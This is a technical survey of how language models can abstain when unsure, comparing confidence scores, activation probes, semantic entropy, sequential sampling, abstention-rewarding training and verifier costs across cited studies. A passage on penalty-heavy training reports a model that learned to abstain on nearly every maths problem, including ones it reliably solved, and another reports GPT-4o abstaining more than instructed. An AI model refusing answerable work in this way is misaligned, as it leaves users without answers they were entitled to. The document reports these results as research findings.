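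The percentage may be less informative than the token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed four models their own answers to multiple-choice questions and asked them to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so each carried some information that the other lacked. Asking in a separate call, as this study did, takes more compute than asking for a percentage alongside the answer, perhaps 0.6*c* for a short question.

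### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Their correctness probe is trained on answers that a judge has marked right or wrong. Their entropy probe is trained without these marks to predict semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning.

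Measuring semantic entropy directly took ten extra runs per question in this study. The entropy probe needs those runs only for its training questions. Phillips and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 700 training questions, labelled each question as above or below the median entropy, and trained the probe to predict the label from the model's activations. The sampling took about 7,000*c*, so the probe uses less compute in total than direct measurement after it has been used on about 700 questions. Both probes read the activations at the last token before the answer begins. A system that abstains at that point uses only the compute needed to read the question, which is about 0.3*c* in the birthday example.

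The study ran four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). The table shows each score's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Token probability | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Both probes | Sampled entropy | Sampled entropy and correctness probe |
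|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 64% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BioASQ | 48% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedicalQA | 22% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 52% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 40% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedicalQA | 23% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
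| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 56% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, BioASQ | 36% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | 17% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 72% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 50% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B, MedicalQA | 23% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

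Each row is based on only 150 test questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, and the averages are more informative. Token probability averages 0.64, the two probes together 0.74, and sampled entropy 0.76. Excess AURC is also close for the last two, at 0.161 for the probes and 0.155 for sampled entropy. On these models, the two probes gave most of the benefit of sampled entropy without its ten extra runs.

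Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding a correctness probe generally improves on entropy alone. The AUROC figures support this best for the scores that need only one run. Adding it improved token probability in ten of the twelve rows, raising the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, and improved the entropy probe in nine. It improved sampled entropy in only five.

The correctness probe was most useful for Qwen on TriviaQA. Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of about zero because the samples all meant the same thing, and some of those answers were wrong. The probe often gave these wrong answers a higher risk. These errors resemble Chauhan's entrenched errors, so a probe might catch some of those with less compute than a separate judge.

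Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the actual rates were from the targets. With both probes, the average gap was 3 to 10 percentage points on TriviaQA, depending on the model. On MedicalQA it was 44 to 66 points, with a system that answered nothing scored as if it had answered every question.

Training the correctness probe took 700 labelled answers, and setting its threshold took another 150. At $0.50 each, the labels cost $425, or 1.5*c* per question over 100,000 questions. Phillips and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which is far cheaper but passes the judge's mistakes on to the probe. Probes also require access to the model's activations. Developers who use a closed model through its provider's interface generally don't have that access, so the provider would have to run the probe.

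### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model can also abstain on its own, without a probe or an outside threshold. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this kind of abstention depends on the model's confidence. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and first recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to its chosen option when it had to answer. Then they added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. The recorded probability predicted when it would abstain, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

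Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention in another model, Gemma 3 27B, by altering its activations. They took the average activations on 25 questions where the model was confident, subtracted the average on 25 where it was not, and added or subtracted the difference as the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the new questions without this change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

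Although confidence drove the decisions, abstaining improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, yet the share of correct answers among those it gave rose from just 63.7% to 69.1%. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of 1,000 questions. If they ranked these answers equally well, giving the same number of answers but choosing the most confident ones would have left at most 19% wrong, compared with the actual 31%. The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o may therefore have been looking for faulty questions as well as judging its own knowledge.

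Gemma's signals for when to abstain were weak. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.59. Cutting the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5% therefore raised the accuracy of its answers only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues also tried writing a confidence threshold into the prompt. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and responded properly only after the researchers reworded the prompt. Putting a threshold in the prompt adds almost no compute, but the developer has to measure its effect on each model.

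Another option is to tell the model how much an error costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, did this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. When a right answer earned one point and an error lost one, stating the scoring rule raised the average score per question for all four:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
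|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule in the prompt adds about 0.1*c* if it takes 40 more input tokens. But even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero when an error lost three or nine points, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

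### Training a model to abstain

Training can change when a model abstains without making its answers more expensive. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's replies to practice questions and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it pays when

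$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for abstaining, the point a correct answer would have earned, and a loss of 1 + λ for an error. The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty for an error at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining. A reward of 0.8 gives the same 90% threshold as a λ of 9.

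*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a λ of 1. Its training method samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. If abstentions and errors scored the same, the model would learn nothing from a group containing only those two. Under *TruthRL*'s reward, the abstentions in such a group score above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question. In a group of right answers and abstentions, the abstentions score below average and become less likely.

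The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, when the model is given retrieved documents. R-Tuning trains a model to imitate reference answers and to reply "I don't know" to questions it never gets right. Finding those questions took 256 samples per training question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
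| Imitating reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. An abstention threshold on the untrained model could not have added right answers, because it only withholds answers. But reinforcement learning that scored abstentions as errors produced even more of them, so the increase in right answers came from training on answering questions rather than from learning to abstain.

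TruthRL is more fairly compared with reinforcement learning for accuracy alone. For every 100 questions, it gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer right ones. A developer could get the same result by training for accuracy alone and then using a confidence score to withhold answers, if this withheld half of the wrong answers and only 6% of the right ones. A yes-or-no score that did this would have an AUROC of 0.72. Phillips and colleagues' probes often reached that level, though on other models and questions.

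Without retrieved documents, the model had less to gain from practice. Averaged over four tests, Llama's errors fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its right answers from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

A larger penalty can make a model abstain on almost every problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right on about 70% of the school maths problems it answered. With a penalty of about 3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if accuracy is above 75%. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and continued to answer 94% of the problems. With a penalty of about 9, the threshold rises to 90%. Accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, but in both runs the model then came to abstain on at least 99% of problems,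 including every one that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

For those easy problems, answering would have had a higher expected reward than abstaining, even at the higher penalty. The model seems to have learned whether answering was better on average and applied that to every problem. These are two runs of a very small model, but they suggest caution about building a large penalty for errors directly into the reward. Developers may get better results by training with a mild penalty and setting a stricter threshold on a confidence score afterwards.

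### Moving along the curve or improving it

A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors even if it has become no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, checked for this effect in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Their test has 700 questions about Minecraft that a supplied wiki can answer, and 300 about features that the game's developers added later. An abstention counts as correct only if the model admits that it lacks the information, not if it denies that the new feature exists.

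Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into Trust-Align 3B raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly abstained from 35.7% to 89.3%. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and declined some that other models answered correctly. Trust-Align 3B and two similar models were on or near the best trade-off between abstaining and answering that the other models in the study achieved. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along this trade-off without improving it.

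Luo and colleagues report a better curve. They compared their method with one that rewards calibration. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the confidence that the model states, the calibration reward is

$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

A model that is right with probability *p* gets its highest average score by stating a confidence of *s* = *p*, which discourages both overclaiming and underclaiming. At *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 scores 0.24. But a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores highest by stating its average accuracy every time, and identical confidences can't be used to rank its answers.

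Luo and colleagues therefore reward the model for how well it ranks its answers. They pool its answers to a batch of questions and rank them by stated confidence. In a pool of ten, the most confident answer earns 2.93 points if right and loses 2.93 if wrong, while the least confident earns or loses 0.10. These weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Training this way also improved the curve on kinds of task the model had not trained on.

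The two findings may be compatible. Trust-Align taught a model when to decline, which gives a single point on the curve, whereas Luo and colleagues trained a score that ranks all the answers. However, the trade-off in DECLINECRAFT comes from other models, many of them larger, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning beat a stricter threshold on the original model. AURC also falls when a model gets more answers right, so a lower AURC doesn't by itself show that the ranking improved.

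OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions, and o4-mini abstained on 1%. If a right answer gains one point, an abstention gains none and an error loses λ points, their scores per 100 questions are 22 − 26λ and 24 − 75λ respectively. The newer model scores higher when λ is above about 0.04, but its score falls below zero when λ is above about 0.85. At λ = 1, a model that always abstained would outscore both.

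The newer model would also have got some questions right if it had answered instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that it became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated the scoring rule, which amounts to telling the model to guess when the score is plain accuracy. Its abstentions could still have been well chosen. If it would have got 30% of all questions right by always guessing, for example, then 15% of its withheld answers would have been right, compared with 46% of those it gave.

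### Is calibration cheaper than accuracy?

OpenAI's claim that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy refers to a paper that uses "calibration" in a narrow sense. The paper's measure is

$$\delta = \left|\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})\right|$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above one particular cut-off, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$ is the total probability that the model gives them, and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is how often such texts occur in the training distribution. As OpenAI points out, this is weaker than the usual measures, which check many levels of confidence. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. It takes almost no computation, and it is useless.

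The paper also proves that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, an efficient algorithm can reach a δ of zero while its error rate stays close to the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets about 20% wrong. Calibration in this sense takes little compute, but it doesn't prevent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues write that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated by this measure.

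The claim also holds for calibration in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's paper reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Rescaling a model's scores can repair this kind of damage with practically no extra compute per answer. To correct GPT-4o's overconfidence, Kumaran and colleagues divided its raw scores by 4.1, a single number they fitted on 1,000 graded questions. In a choice between two options, this turns a confidence of 99% into about 75%.

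Neither the proofs nor the repair shows that ranking hard cases takes little compute. In OpenAI's Māori example the model has learned none of the language, and in the birthday proof a fact was either in the training data or not, so reliable answers are easy to tell from guesses. This is harder when a model has seen a fact a few times and stored it imperfectly, or when one step of a long calculation may be wrong. Ranking those answers requires evidence about each one, and gathering it could take as much compute as answering the question.

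The results so far suggest that ranking gets harder as the questions do. In Phillips and colleagues' study, the two probes together had an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, where the models got 61% right, 0.73 on BioASQ (44% right) and 0.66 on MedicalQA (21% right). Increasing model size alone may not solve this. Across 20 open models, Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more accurately, but size had no significant link to how often a model abstained for lack of information.

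More compute did not reliably help on the hardest questions either. On MedicalQA, Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.57 with its two probes to 0.77 with ten extra samples, but the other three models averaged 0.69 with the probes and 0.68 with the samples.

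## How many repeated samples does reliable abstention need?

A chatbot asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, which was enough to show that it was guessing. Most cases are less clear. If a model gives the same date in seven runs out of ten, a developer has to decide whether that is enough agreement to release the answer, and whether ten runs are enough to measure agreement reliably.

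### From samples to a score

Self-consistency is the simplest way to use repeated runs. The system asks the same question several times and returns the most common answer. As *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) explains, this estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. The agreement rate, which is the share of samples that match the most common answer, can then serve as a confidence score. Developers mainly use self-consistency to make answers more accurate, so the extra runs can improve the answer as well as provide a score.

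Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can give the same date in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this in four steps:

1. Sample *n* answers, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a small language model can check.
3. Compute the entropy of the group sizes.
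4. Withhold the answer if the entropy is above a threshold.

If $n_k$ is the number of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\ln\frac{n_k}{n}$$

Suppose that ten samples give one date six times, a second date three times and a third date once. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. If three of the six matching answers said "7 March" and three said "March 7", the entropy without the grouping step would be 1.31.

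Entropy also distinguishes between cases with the same agreement rate. If six of a model's ten answers match, the agreement rate is 60% whether the other four match each other or all differ. The entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

### The 2024 results and what came after

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made semantic entropy well known. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how random the model's choice of tokens is) and used them to judge a separate answer generated at a low temperature. Each question therefore took about 11*c*, not counting the compute for grouping the samples.

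In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) followed the same procedure with varying numbers of samples. With five samples from Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85 on four question sets. The probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true did worse than chance. These results make repeated sampling worth considering.

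Later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of detecting false answers on 17 data sets, giving every sampling method the same five samples. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.62 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 on Qwen3 8B. Perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the average negative log-likelihood of their tokens, reached 0.66 and 0.65 respectively on the same models, using a single answer.

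Semantic entropy performed about the same in both studies, which ran Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA with five samples. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Ciosek and colleagues' tests and 0.79 in Li and colleagues'. The score from a single run, however, had an AUROC of 0.61 in the earlier study and 0.83 in the later one. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues averaged over tokens, while the earlier study seems to have used the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. Part of semantic entropy's early advantage may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline. Villani and colleagues' results with a single-run score also suggest this.

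The grouping step can also discard useful information. On Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.69 by measuring only how much the wording of the same five samples overlapped. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found a larger effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on their seven question sets, and was at chance (0.50) when the model had to read amounts from photographs of handwritten cheques. Using degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups raised the cheque score to 0.77 with the same samples. The fixed groups were made of answers whose numerical representations were close, so two amounts that differ by one digit could easily end up in the same group. A developer who sees very little disagreement should check the grouping before drawing more samples.

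### How precisely samples measure agreement

Suppose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of giving a particular answer. If the samples are independent, the share of *n* samples that give this answer has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.7, this is about 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

A threshold on ten samples is unreliable for borderline questions because chance largely determines whether the system answers or says "I don't know". If a system answers when at least eight of ten samples agree, it will release an answer with a true agreement rate of 70% about 38% of the time. With 100 samples and the same 80% threshold, it would do so about 2% of the time.

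Even if ten out of ten samples match, the model could still give a different answer up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With five out of five, the limit is 45%. Entropy estimates from small batches also tend to be too low because the batches miss rare answers. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be absent from 35% of ten-sample batches.

### Where the gains level off

Ranking a set of questions takes fewer samples than measuring agreement on a single question. The table shows the average AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 7B on three of Ciosek and colleagues' question sets, two with general questions and one with arithmetic problems. The counting method uses the formula above.

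| Samples | Counting | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A single sample has an entropy of zero whatever the answer, so counting starts at 0.5. With counting, each sample between the second and the fifth added about 0.03, and each of the next two added less than 0.01.

Ciosek and colleagues' Bayesian method does better than counting with few samples because it allows for meanings that haven't appeared yet, based on how many meanings earlier questions produced. It also uses the probability the model gave each sampled text. If the model gave one answer a probability of 0.95, all other answers share the remaining 0.05, so the entropy must be low even if that answer is the only sample. With two samples, this method did almost as well as counting did with five.

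Other studies found that the gains level off at a different number of samples. For models that reason before answering, *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that two consistency scores peaked at about 11 samples. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and found no consistent gain.

One reason for the early levelling-off is that few questions are borderline. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had three models answer each question six times. On TriviaQA, the models got about 66% of questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. Their answers were mixed on fewer than 4% of questions, and on about 5% in a harder set. These runs used a lower temperature than Ciosek and colleagues did, which makes mixed answers rarer. Still, if most questions are far from any sensible threshold, a few samples are enough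 to tell which side they fall on.

### Stopping when the answers agree

A system can save samples by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose that a developer wants to release answers that the model repeats 80% of the time and withhold those that it repeats only 50% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The system fixes a first answer, draws further samples one by one, and keeps a running total:

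- A sample that matches the first answer adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.
- A sample that doesn't match subtracts 0.92, since ln(0.2/0.5) is −0.92.
- The system answers when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and abstains when it reaches −2.94.

Seven matches in a row are enough to answer, and four mismatches in a row are enough to abstain. Dividing the expected final total by the average change per sample gives the expected number of samples:

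$$\frac{0.9 \times 2.94}{0.8(0.47) - 0.2(0.92)} \approx 14 \quad\text{at 80\%}, \qquad \frac{0.9 \times 2.94}{0.5(0.92) - 0.5(0.47)} \approx 12 \quad\text{at 50\%}$$

The real averages are slightly higher because the last sample usually carries the total past the limit. A test with a fixed number of samples would need about 24 to achieve the same error rates.

The saving depends on how consistently the model answers the question. If the model repeats its answer 98% of the time, the test stops after exactly seven samples in 87% of cases. At an agreement rate of about 66%, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test takes about as many samples as one with a fixed number of samples. A developer can cap the number of samples and have the model abstain if the test reaches the cap.

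*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to reasoning problems, for which self-consistency often takes 40 to 64 samples, and reports similar accuracy with much less compute. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) stops when the probability that the leading answer holds a majority reaches a threshold. It initially assumes that every rate of agreement is equally likely, so four matching samples are enough for a 95% threshold. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and can stop if the two results match, which is arguably better evidence than a match between two runs of the same method.

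*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. On five reasoning tests, this cut the average number of runs by 58%, from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary self-consistency.

These savings come from finding the most common answer, which is easier than deciding whether to abstain. Four matching samples make it likely that the system has found the model's most common answer, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 47%. A developer who wants to release only answers with 80% agreement needs more samples. Ciosek and colleagues' result is more relevant because it concerns detecting errors. Their method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. It keeps sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so it uses more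 samples on harder questions.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* describes a stopping rule that guarantees a limit on the probability of stopping on an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. The threshold in *Let's Sample Step by Step* looks like a probability but doesn't necessarily provide this guarantee. Neither rule limits the probability that the answer is wrong.

According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples that self-consistency needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top answers. If two answers split 55% to 45%, finding the leader takes about 36 times as many samples as it does for an 80% to 20% split. A system that can abstain can skip the extra samples in close cases, since it would normally withhold whichever answer led.

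### What the samples cost

Ten complete runs take 10*c*, but they all start from the same prompt. If the provider processes and charges for the prompt only once, *n* samples cost

$$p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + n\,p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}}$$

In the birthday example on Claude Fable 5.2, the prompt accounts for 29% of *c*. The table compares the two ways of charging and gives the standard error for a 70% agreement rate.

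| Samples | Prompt charged every time | Prompt charged once | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5*c* | 3.9*c* | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10*c* | 7.4*c* | 0.14 |
| 14 | 14*c* | 10.3*c* | 0.12 |
| 24 | 24*c* | 17.4*c* | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100*c* | 71.7*c* | 0.05 |

Sharing the prompt saves much more when the prompt is long. If the system adds a 2,500-token web page to the question, one answer costs $0.0228 and ten separate runs cost $0.228. Charging for the prompt only once reduces this to $0.041, 1.8 times the cost of one answer.

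Grouping the answers can cost more than generating them. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, which would add 27*c* if each cost 0.6*c*, like the verifier call priced earlier. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the same 45 calls would cost about 0.7*c*. For dates and numbers, ordinary code can convert the answers to a standard format and compare them without a model.

Running the samples in parallel saves the user's time but no computation. Suppose each run takes two seconds. The sequential test needs about 14 runs at 80% agreement, which takes 28 seconds. Running 24 in parallel takes about two seconds if the provider has the capacity. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 26 seconds are worth about 77*c*, while stopping early saves only 10*c* of computation. The sequential test therefore makes sense when nobody is waiting for the answer. In live chat, drawing samples in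 parallel batches of about seven would be better, since seven matches are enough to stop.

Li and colleagues also found that generating the extra answers took most of the compute in methods that use them. Whether the extra answers improved on a single answer depended on the task. For Llama 3.2 3B, overlap in wording between answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on question answering, the same as perplexity from a single answer. On programming problems, overlap scored 0.72 and perplexity scored 0.54.

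### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling measures only how consistent a model's answers are, so it can't detect the entrenched errors Chauhan describes. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 only makes a system more confident in those errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors. They took a model's answer at a temperature of zero, drew 15 more samples at 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well several scores distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied across samples. The table gives the average AUROC over four open models and two question sets.

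| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, so semantic entropy was almost bound to fail here, and the other rows are more informative. Token probability was also poor at finding these errors, so a model that repeats a mistake tends to assign it a high probability. The probe's performance fell less, which is consistent with Phillips and colleagues' results.

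Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A method that can only find errors that vary therefore misses a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

Pawar and colleagues' results show how common such errors can be. Among questions that a model got wrong, the share on which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Some of this probably reflects their grouping method, but the effect on detection is easy to calculate. An error with an entropy of zero can never rank as more doubtful than a right answer. At best it ties, which counts as half a success. If *s* is the share of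 errors with an entropy of zero, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The limit is 0.805 when *s* is 39% and 0.505 when it is 99%. More samples raise the limit only if they include an answer with a different meaning.

The token probabilities of the same samples can help detect some of these errors without further sampling. When all the samples fell into one group, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven question sets. But depending on the set, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers still scored as more certain than the median right answer.

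A model can also repeat an error when it knows the right answer. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different but natural instructions. The three models then got 4% to 11% of them wrong, depending on the model and question set. The researchers counted an error as confident if the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By semantic entropy, 15% to 31% of the instruction-tuned models' errors were confident. Across all the models and three measures of certainty, the range was 9% to 43%. That means Mistral 7B made confident errors on roughly 0.6% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 1.8% of those it knew in the harder set.

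These errors suggest that a system could make better use of the same number of samples by varying the wording of the instructions between them. The model had given the right answer under one set of instructions and the wrong one under another, so varied wording could have revealed the conflict. It wouldn't catch every such error. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt styles on the harder set, 13% to 27% of the confident errors found with either style appeared with both, compared with 4% to 10% for errors picked at random. Rewording also can't help when the model never learned the right answer.

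Long answers add another difficulty, because one false claim can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). If a biography has already given the wrong birthplace, samples that continue from that text are likely to agree on details that fit the error. A system that checks long answers claim by claim should therefore give most weight to the first sign of doubt and rely less on low entropy in the sentences after it.

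Different models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them and gave a different answer at least some of the time on the rest.

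## When is a separate verifier worth its cost?

A verifier is a second model or a program that judges proposed answers. It may catch mistakes that more samples would only repeat. The system releases the answers the verifier accepts and abstains on the rest. The benefit depends on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts, which depends on how much it has in common with the model that wrote them.

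### Types of verifier

Some verifiers output only a score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on right and wrong solutions to maths problems. It has 1.5 billion parameters and reads each solution once. Checking 32 solutions from a model with 32 billion parameters took 2% as much computation as generating them.

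Other verifiers write out their reasoning before they judge a solution. With Montgomery and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier, checking a solution took about 1.5 times as much computation as generating it. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used about 13,000 tokens per check on competition maths problems.

Evidence checkers split an answer into claims, search for sources and compare each claim with the text they find. An answer with ten claims may need ten searches.

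Programs can verify some answers without a language model. Unit tests run code on sample inputs, and proof checkers test every step of a formal proof. Neither uses tokens, but someone has to write the tests or translate the question into formal language. A proof checker accepts practically no invalid proofs, so the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question. Unit tests can miss bugs on inputs they don't try. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that wrong programs from more capable models pass such tests more often.

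The table gives the cost of checking the birthday answer, in units of *c*, the cost of a plain answer on Claude Fable 5.2.

| Verifier | What it adds | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program | No tokens | About 0 |
| Small model, short verdict | GPT-5.6 Luna reads 150 tokens and returns 10 | 0.015*c* |
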